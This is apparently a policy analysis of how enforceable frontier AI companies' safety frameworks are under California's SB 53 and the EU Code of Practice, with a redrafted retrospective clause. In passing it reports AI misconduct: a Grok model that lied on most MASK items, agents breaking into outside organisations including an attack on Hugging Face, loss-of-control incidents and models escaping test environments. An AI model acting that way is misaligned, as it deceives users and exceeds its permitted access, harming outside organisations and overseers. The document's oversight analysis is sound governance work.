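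The claim stalls at the third step. As Gallagher quotes the commitment, Google had to evaluate the model, and Google says that it did. The group can show that Google published no evaluation at the time, but the quoted clause didn't require publication. Google's two answers are hard to reconcile, since further evaluations would have been unnecessary if the old ones applied, but an outsider can't tell which answer is accurate.

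In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI responded that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project objected that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act as agents. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

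This is the clearest of the alleged breaches because the model's score exceeded the numerical limit in the framework. xAI could contest only the scope of the rule. But the release came four months before SB 53's main duties took effect, so it could not lead to a penalty under the Act.

The Midas Project argues that Anthropic's compliance framework contains little that could be breached, because Anthropic defined risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them. The group does not accuse Anthropic of breaking the framework. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance, since in the group's view Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. An enforcer who counted only proven breaches could therefore rate Anthropic above a company that made a more exact promise and missed it once.

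### How officials have responded

After the February accusation, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A representative told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that on 30 September, about two weeks after Fortune reported the second accusation, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

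Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified about the Hugging Face attack at a legislative hearing on 10 August. Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, although about 700 agents had taken part. The Act itself sets that threshold, so a more precise framework would not have changed his answer.

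Bonta's November lawsuit overlaps with the experts' doubts about misalignment safeguards, but its claims of deception and public nuisance can succeed regardless of what the Preparedness Framework required.

Gallagher notes that no independent body settles disagreements about a framework's wording before a model is released. In practice, the company's interpretation stands until a regulator or court rejects it. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex was already on the market when the Midas Project made its accusation.

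### Which wording made a claim provable

Critics benefited most when a company had set a fixed limit on a result it published. With its 50% limit, xAI could dispute only whether the limit applied to a coding model. A named rating also helped. Once OpenAI had publicly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high, it could hardly argue that the model was outside the category, so the dispute shifted to whether the clause had a second condition.

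Three kinds of wording left alleged breaches unresolved. The first was a trigger whose conditions the drafter had not fully written out, so OpenAI could later add long-range autonomy as a condition. The second was a promise to evaluate without a promise to publish, so Google could answer with a statement that no outsider could check. The third was a promise to publish without specifying how much. OpenAI's word "details" looks less like a hedge than "where appropriate and practicable", but it may do more to defeat the September claim. Deleting the second phrase from section 2.2 would oblige OpenAI to use tiers, but still not clearly to publish them.

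The two clauses behind critics' clearest claims of breach do not appear in the current SB 53 frameworks of xAI and OpenAI. xAI removed its MASK limit in June 2026, and OpenAI's requirement for misalignment safeguards at a high cybersecurity rating appears only in its Preparedness Framework.

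## Whether the EU rules penalize vague frameworks

Neither the EU's rules nor California's set a fine specifically for vague wording. A vague framework is a bigger legal risk in the EU than in California, because the Code lists what a framework must contain and the AI Office can judge both whether a company's text is good enough and whether the company followed it. But the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used them against any framework's wording.

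### What the Code requires a framework to contain

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set a general standard for frameworks and then list the contents. (They are the independent experts whom the Commission appointed to draft the chapter.)

The general standard is that a framework must be "state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what developers of the most advanced models accept as best. A company therefore can't defend a thin section by pointing out that its rivals' sections are just as thin. The AI Office would still have to show what the forefront is, which the glossary doesn't specify. It could use the SaferAI study's composite of the best provisions already in companies'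 frameworks.

The required contents are more concrete:

- *Risk tiers.* For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
- *Acceptance criteria.* The company describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies why that method works. It must also leave a safety margin.
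- *Safeguards.* The company gives a high-level description of the safeguards it would need at each tier.
- *Forecasts.* The company estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and states its assumptions.
- *Trigger points.* The company describes and justifies the points in a model's life at which it will run extra, lighter tests.
- *Changes.* Every update comes with a changelog, a version number and a date.

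A company may replace tiers with other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four the Code names. METR reads the Code as also requiring companies to describe how they will carry out the chapter's commitments on assessing and mitigating risk. If so, a very short framework would be hard to defend.

### OpenAI's public text beside the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is only the public summary of what the company gives the AI Office. Gaps in it do not prove a breach, but they show what the AI Office should look for in the full version.

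| Code | OpenAI's public document |
|---|---|
| Tiers for all four named risks | Tiers for three; none for harmful manipulation |
| At least one tier the model has not reached | Three cyber tiers, the highest of which GPT-6 Astra may have reached |
| Safeguards for each tier | No safeguards tied to a particular tier |
| Forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers | None |
| Trigger points, with a justification | Two examples that trigger points "may include"; no justification |
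| A changelog for every update | A changelog for "material updates" |
| Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |

The Code makes no exception for exploratory work on harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's framework would not satisfy it without tiers for that risk. The full version may have a tier, because the public version's section on manipulation includes the sentence "This risk tier is subject to further research" without setting out any tier.

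If GPT-6 Astra's "critical" cyber rating under the Preparedness Framework corresponds to Tier 3, then Astra has reached OpenAI's highest cyber tier, and the Code would require OpenAI to define another. Without that rule, a company could have no further written limits just when its models were most dangerous.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's tiers are measurable. OpenAI describes them in words, for example as a model "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long tasks. It says it has set in advance which test results suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but it doesn't publish them. The AI Office could ask for them.

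### Where the Code itself hedges

Samwald and colleagues use many of the qualifiers that critics dislike in company frameworks, and some of these qualifiers let a developer hedge and still comply.

| Code's wording | Room for the developer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" safety mitigations | Chooses the safeguards; the Code's list is only illustrative | They must be robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them |
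| "High-level description" of safeguards at each tier | Can be brief | Every tier needs a description |
| Trigger points based on, "e.g.", time or training compute | Chooses the intervals | Must justify the choice |
| Risk estimates that may be "qualitative" | Can rate a risk "moderate" without a number | Must use at least state-of-the-art methods |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" | Chooses the response | Can't proceed until it has determined that the risk is acceptable |
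| Publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" | Can publish little | The AI Office gets the unredacted framework |

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. Under that definition, the AI Office can disagree with a company about whether a measure is appropriate. When a company uses the word in its own framework, it usually leaves that judgment to itself.

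A word like "appropriate" can therefore be reasonable in the Code but evasive in a framework. The Code has to cover many developers, so it tells each one to work out which safeguards are appropriate and should get the answer in that developer's framework. A company that promises "appropriate safety mitigations" without naming any has repeated the Code's instruction without answering it.

Under the glossary, as under Zhu's rule for company texts, items introduced by "including" are the minimum required.

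Samwald and colleagues included a limited competitor clause. A model is exempt from the chapter's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's security clause, because a closed rival with poor security doesn't trigger it.

The largest gap is that the Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each company must define and justify its own criteria, so a company whose tiers are clear and measurable but very permissive could satisfy most of the drafting requirements. The AI Office could reject the justification, but it would have to argue about the level of risk itself, which is much harder than showing that a tier is missing.

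### What the AI Office can do

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the voluntary Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, but xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Developers can be fined for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching the Code. For the most advanced models, the Act's main duties are in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A signatory with a vague framework loses its simplest way of showing that it meets those duties, but it could still do so by other means. Following the Code doesn't rule out a fine either, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to Samwald and colleagues.

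The Commission acts through the AI Office, which can use increasingly strong powers:

1. *Request information.* The AI Office can demand technical documentation, model reports and other compliance material. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a company that doesn't answer, or whose answer is incomplete or misleading, can be liable for a fine.
2. *Evaluate the model.* It can obtain access and run its own tests.
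3. *Require measures.* It can order a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. *Fine the company.* WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first power matters most for vague wording. If a company's framework says it uses "appropriate" safeguards, and the company repeats this when the AI Office asks which safeguards it uses, the answer is incomplete and the company risks a fine for that alone. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that refusing a request is a separate ground for a fine.

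The EU's maximum fine is far higher than California's. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with annual turnover above €500 million. The limit is based on a full year, but 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone would be $510 million, or 510 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission may fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when setting the amount.

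The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this timetable. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The start date for enforcement against general-purpose models remained the one given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

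*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission adopts those rules, a company could face a fine for an inadequate framework years after replacing it.

### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects the documents to be ready.

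Later requests concerned incidents. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. This is the closest the AI Office has come to publicly rejecting a company's disclosures, but nothing in the account indicates that the documents were frameworks.

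*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The last question could involve the frameworks, since a company that changed its practices may also have had to update its framework. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month.

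*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models. But no fine or order against a framework appears to have followed by early December, and the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on how detailed a framework must be. The Office does chair a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make application of the Code consistent, and such guidance could be developed there.

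It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The answer affects how much a scope clause can exclude. OpenAI writes that its processes apply to models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", while under the Code signatories are also to take into account the models they are developing and using. If the Act covers unreleased models, "in some cases" could leave out systems that OpenAI had a duty to cover.

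### What outsiders can check

The public gets at most an edited summary, and EU confidentiality rules protect the full frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office. The Code makes publication conditional, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents it as an obligation.

An outsider who finds a vague clause in a summary therefore can't tell whether the framework itself is vague or the company left the detail out of the summary. OpenAI's missing forecasts could be in the version it gave the AI Office. A critic can fairly write that the public text contains no forecasts, but not that OpenAI has failed to make any. Outsiders also can't confirm that the full version fills the gaps, so they can't fairly praise the company for filling them.

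The AI Office may also assess a framework without publishing its findings. In its yearly review, each signatory must record and explain any failure to follow its framework. Those records would show how the signatory had used its discretion, but the Code does not require it to publish them.

### One hedged clause under both laws

OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations". Suppose it ran none for a year.

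| Question | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What would the regulator compare OpenAI's conduct with? | OpenAI's published framework | The Code, and the AI Act's duties behind it |
| Would running no tests be a breach? | Almost certainly not, because "may" allows it | It would depart from the Code; whether it broke the Act would depend on what else OpenAI did |
| Could the regulator object to the clause itself? | Only by arguing that it doesn't describe an approach | Yes, because the Code requires such tests and a justification of when they happen |
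| Could the regulator order a change? | Not under SB 53 | Yes |

The EU's AI Office can assess whether OpenAI's commitments were adequate as well as whether the company kept them, which is the main question in California. OpenAI could respond that the Code lets signatories choose their own trigger points. Its full framework may also contain a firm commitment, and it might have assessed the model thoroughly in other ways. But it would have to support its response with evidence, whereas in California pointing to the word "may" would be almost a complete answer.

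The two laws also give companies opposite incentives about how precise to make their frameworks. A precise promise, such as a test at each doubling of training compute, adds to a company's legal risk in California. In the EU, the same promise helps the company show that its framework is adequate, and one missed test may lead only to a request to fix the problem. A company can avoid the conflict by publishing a hedged text for California and giving the AI Office a more exact one. OpenAI's arrangement allows this, though there is no evidence that OpenAI chose it for this reason.

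One sentence in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework might let California enforce the EU standard. OpenAI "commits to ensuring" that the framework is "state-of-the-art", and SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with it. The Attorney General could argue that a clause well behind the forefront breaks this commitment. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art", so he would probably have to use the Code's definition. No one appears to have tried this argument.

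### Assessments of the EU approach

Supporters value the Code mainly because it makes companies decide early. AI Frontiers argues that measurable tiers force a company to decide in advance which levels of capability are unacceptable, instead of using its discretion around the time of release. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point but notes that developers still choose how much risk to accept.

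That benefit depends on how easily a company can change its tiers. Under the Code, a company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but the measure on updates does not clearly set the same deadline. The company must send the AI Office each update but doesn't need its approval. A developer could therefore loosen a tier shortly before a release, leaving the AI Office to object afterwards.

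Critics in civil society worry more about verification. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their criticism applies even to precise frameworks, since a company can state an exact threshold and misreport the result.

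The chapter's drafters also doubted the AI Office's capacity. In a July 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind but urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, review the chapter about every two years and issue ongoing guidance. Applying a standard as general as "state-of-the-art" requires people who know the current state of the art, and the drafters warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking the frontier.

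They also recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel. The AI Office has since launched one, along with a complaint tool, according to Mätzler. An employee who has seen both the full framework and the company's daily practice could use the whistleblower channel to report a gap between the two that readers of the public summary could not find.

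## When discretion is justified and how to make a clause checkable

Neither California nor the EU expects a framework to settle every decision in advance, and one that tried would probably be bad. A drafter has to choose which decisions to leave open and what to promise about how the company will make them. Companies have good arguments for leaving many decisions open, but few of those arguments justify keeping no record of how they decided.

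### The case for discretion

Tests for dangerous capabilities are still unreliable, so a company that commits to rules early may choose the wrong ones. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its quick tests could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but they did not show that it had. Slower laboratory studies helped little because stronger models came out before the results were ready.

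EU legislators reasoned in a similar way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes, explains that they wrote the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models in broad terms and left the detail to the Code of Practice because the technology was so new.

Fixed rules can also go out of date quickly. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered small models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this provision because of R1, a cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A developer that reached the same capabilities by another technique might not have been covered. Legislators later removed the provision.

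A third argument for discretion is that strict promises put pressure on the people who have to keep them. The best statement of it is Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. If a test result forces a company to pause, everyone who interprets the test knows the consequences of a positive result. The strict promise then moves discretion from the decision to pause to the judgement that a model has crossed a line, which is even harder for outsiders to check. A legal penalty adds to that pressure and gives companies a reason to promise less.

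The argument that did most to change a real commitment is about competition. Anthropic had promised to pause by itself if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in version 3, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, those others would set the pace, the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that no single company could achieve some of the protections it had planned for more dangerous models, such as security against the best-resourced state attackers, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

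The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues argues more generally that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed. California Assembly staff cited the same dilemma in their analysis of SB 53, quoting the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". SB 53 addresses the dilemma through the "trust but verify" bargain from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

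### The case against

Hedged and deferred promises leave regulators little to verify, and Stelling and colleagues found few independent checks inside the companies to make up for this. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Discretion matters less when someone independent oversees its use, but most companies' published frameworks describe no such oversight.

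Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that the deepest expertise is inside the companies and should inform the rules, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them".

Competitor clauses can also lower everyone's standards when several developers have them. Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 70% of dangerous requests, and each may relax its safeguards to match a competitor's comparable model. The first two can drop to 70% without breaking their commitments. If the third later drops to 50%, they can follow it. Unless the clauses also require companies to tighten their safeguards when rivals improve, they let safeguards weaken step by step and do nothing to strengthen them.

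The arguments for discretion also justify less of it than they seem to. Fixed rules go out of date, but a company can revise a precise rule whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and the reason. Tests are unreliable, so one score shouldn't decide everything, but a company can still say which results it will look at. Karnofsky's point about pressure is a good one, and it suggests that judgements about thresholds need more outside scrutiny, since that is where the pressure falls.

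Anthropic's competition argument is the hardest to answer, because a pause by one company could well leave the frontier to less careful ones. But the argument rests on Anthropic's own predictions about its rivals, and Anthropic benefits commercially from those predictions. It is also largely an argument for a common rule, since a law that binds all developers would remove the difficulty of stopping alone, while a private exception for each would make it permanent. Even if Anthropic is right that it should sometimes carry on, the argument doesn't justify concealing that it has reached that point. Anthropic partly accepts this in Version 3, which commits it to regular public reports on the risks of its models.

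The Carnegie argument has a similar limit, because the state cannot verify a decision that leaves no record. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

### Four questions for a discretion clause

A company can commit to a procedure for making a decision while keeping discretion over what it decides. A reader can tell whether a clause does this by asking four questions.

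1. *Who decides?* The clause should name a role that one person or a defined group holds. Google DeepMind's phrase "the appropriate governance function" names nobody.
2. *On what evidence?* The clause should name the event that forces a decision and the main things the decider must consider. "If needed" does neither.
3. *By when?* The clause needs a deadline and a default if the deadline passes.
4. *What does the company record, and who sees it?* At a minimum, someone outside the team that made the decision should receive the reasons. Publication is better where it doesn't help an attacker.

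Making a clause checkable can be harder than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, compares the proposal's undefined term "critical safety incident" with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report.

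The Institute for Security and Technology also shows why a deadline needs to specify what happens if it is missed. Under OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate a model before release. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. Similarly, a company's commitment to decide within ten days means little if it can go ahead without a decision once the ten days have passed.

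The four questions test whether outsiders can check a decision, not whether it is right, so a clause can pass all four and still lead to a bad decision. They are worth applying where a company reserves the power to skip a safeguard, accept a risk, or decide that a promise doesn't apply, but an engineer choosing between two equivalent tests doesn't need to record the decision.

Competitor clauses can pass too. The one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is better than most here. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but OpenAI commits to first confirming that the risks have really changed, and to acknowledging the adjustment publicly. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which limits how far competition can weaken them. The clause would be stronger if OpenAI also promised to name the rival model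 and to acknowledge the adjustment before it takes effect, so that critics could test the comparison while the decision could still be changed.

### Rewriting a promise to hold a retrospective

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". This clause doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, even though a retrospective, which is a review of what went wrong and what to change, is one of the cheapest safety measures a company can offer.

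| Question | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Doesn't identify anyone |
| On what evidence? | "If needed", with no event that forces the question |
| By when? | No deadline for deciding or for finishing |
| What is the record, and who sees it? | No record and no reader |

The clause contains two hedges, "may" and "if needed". Changing "may" to "will" would still let OpenAI decide when a retrospective is needed, and deleting only "if needed" would leave OpenAI free not to conduct one. Removing both hedges would require a retrospective every time, which could be unworkable. A full review of each loss of control alleged in Bonta's complaint would probably have produced 80 thin documents instead of a few good ones.

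It makes more sense to require a decision each time and leave the retrospective itself to judgement. OpenAI could write:

> When we learn that one of our models or agents may have caused a critical safety incident, as SB 53 defines it, or may have entered a system outside OpenAI without permission, our incident officer will decide within 10 business days whether to conduct a retrospective. The officer will conduct one unless the evidence shows that no safeguard failed. If the officer does not decide in time, we will conduct one. We will finish each retrospective within 60 days. The officer may extend that period once, by up to 60 days. The officer will record the reasons for every refusal and extension, and we will send those reasons and every finished retrospective to our Safety Advisory Group and the California Office of Emergency Services within five business days. Every six months we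 will publish the number of these events, the number of retrospectives and the reason for each refusal.

The periods are examples, and OpenAI could choose longer ones without making the clause harder to check. The second trigger matters more. By the state's account, the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a clause that relied on the statutory definition alone would have missed the best-known incident of the year. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, asked state officials for advice on widening that definition to cover loss-of-control incidents, but a company can write a broader trigger without waiting for the legislature.

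Under this wording, OpenAI would have to consider whether to conduct a retrospective, but it could decide against one, choose how deep to go, take longer over a hard case, and decide what to change afterwards.

| What OpenAI does after an incident | Current clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Holds no retrospective and records nothing | Complies | Breach, which a regulator could prove by asking for the decision |
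| Refuses a retrospective and gives an honest reason | Complies | Complies if the evidence shows that no safeguard failed |
| Takes five months over a retrospective | Complies | Breach, because the limit is 120 days |
| Publishes no figures for a year | Complies | Breach that anyone could see |

"No safeguard failed" is still a judgement, and a company could interpret it loosely. But the reason would be on the public record, so the Attorney General would have a statement to test, which he doesn't have under the current clause. If OpenAI wrote that no safeguard had failed when its own staff had concluded otherwise, he could argue that it had made a false statement about its compliance with its framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

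There are two serious objections to the rewrite. First, written reasons can become evidence in a lawsuit, and staff who know this may write less candidly. The clause reduces that risk by keeping the retrospective out of the public version, but a court could still order OpenAI to produce it. Second, the clause gives OpenAI an incentive to promise less, since it could miss any deadline it sets. A company reluctant to go that far could use a shorter version: "Within 10 business days of any such event, our incident officer will decide whether to conduct a retrospective, and we will publish the decision and the reason." This version specifies who decides, what triggers the decision, when it is due and what must be published, and carrying it out takes about as much effort as a changelog entry.

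### What could require drafting like this

A few companies might adopt such clauses voluntarily, but the legal incentives in California discourage it. Several newer laws and proposals add an outside check on developers, and one of them might also set minimum content for frameworks.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check on developers |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Optional; developers disclose whether they used one |
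| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026 | Annual independent audit, mandatory |
| California, SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary audit by a state-approved body |
| California, AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Auditors must register; developers need not hire one |
| California, Assure Act | Proposed | Auditors placed inside major AI companies |
| Michigan, H.B. 4668 | Early stages as of June | Mandatory outside evaluation |
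| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The final text of New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's SB 53 than the version the legislature first passed. Legislators originally required outside evaluation of models, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and that the signed text requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. A hedged description of outside testing would therefore probably satisfy both laws.

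Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It requires annual audits by independent third parties, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). This is the strongest outside check in the three states' laws, and it should catch a company that quietly breaks its framework. It may do less about vagueness, because an auditor who checks conduct against the company's own framework will find no breach of a clause that says only what the company "may" do. A clean audit report could even make a vague framework look better.

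On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits from then on (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

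Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither SB 53 nor SB 813 requires a developer to undergo an audit. A company that chooses one under SB 813 gets some help if it is later sued over harm from its AI, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. SB 53 gives companies no such reason to let auditors in.

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua. For a frontier developer, state law includes SB 53, which mostly holds a company to its own framework, so the difficulty in Illinois would arise here too. An earlier version of SB 813 would have partly addressed this. According to California Assembly staff, it would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and separate "advanced safety standards" for systems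 that went well beyond them. An auditor applying the higher standards could give a low rating to a framework that was legal but had no substance.

The state is moving faster than the statutes require. Newsom's September order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and sets a second deadline of 1 December 2027, apparently for the auditor registry. Newsom also asked for advice on requiring independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and on placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large developers.

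The state baseline standard that the recommendations from the Governor of California call for is the most promising place to require answers to the four questions. The state could require every clause that reserves a decision about a severe risk to name the decider, the trigger, the deadline and the record, without dictating any safeguards. Such a rule would not go out of date when tests improve, and an auditor without deep technical knowledge could check compliance. Checks that need less technical knowledge are useful because lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

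Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more of them (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Like the Illinois law, it would improve how frameworks are checked more directly than how they are drafted.

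*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require companies to record how they make discretionary decisions, since internal controls are largely rules about who approves what and with what documentation. But the accord is voluntary, may not affect the wording of published frameworks, and does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both have frameworks.

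ARI proposes that the federal government hold every developer's published framework to minimum standards that define what counts as adequate, with independent assurance that companies meet them. Of the proposals, this one targets vague frameworks most directly, because a regulator could reject a clause as inadequate even if the company had followed it. It would also address Anthropic's worry about acting alone, since its rivals would have to meet the same minimum. Its weakness is that somebody would have to define "adequate" in enough detail for a company to know when it had met the standard.

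None of this will change frameworks soon. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, according to Moses, so an Assure Act passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to speed it up. The federal government may also resist, since the Justice Department already has a task force to challenge state AI laws.
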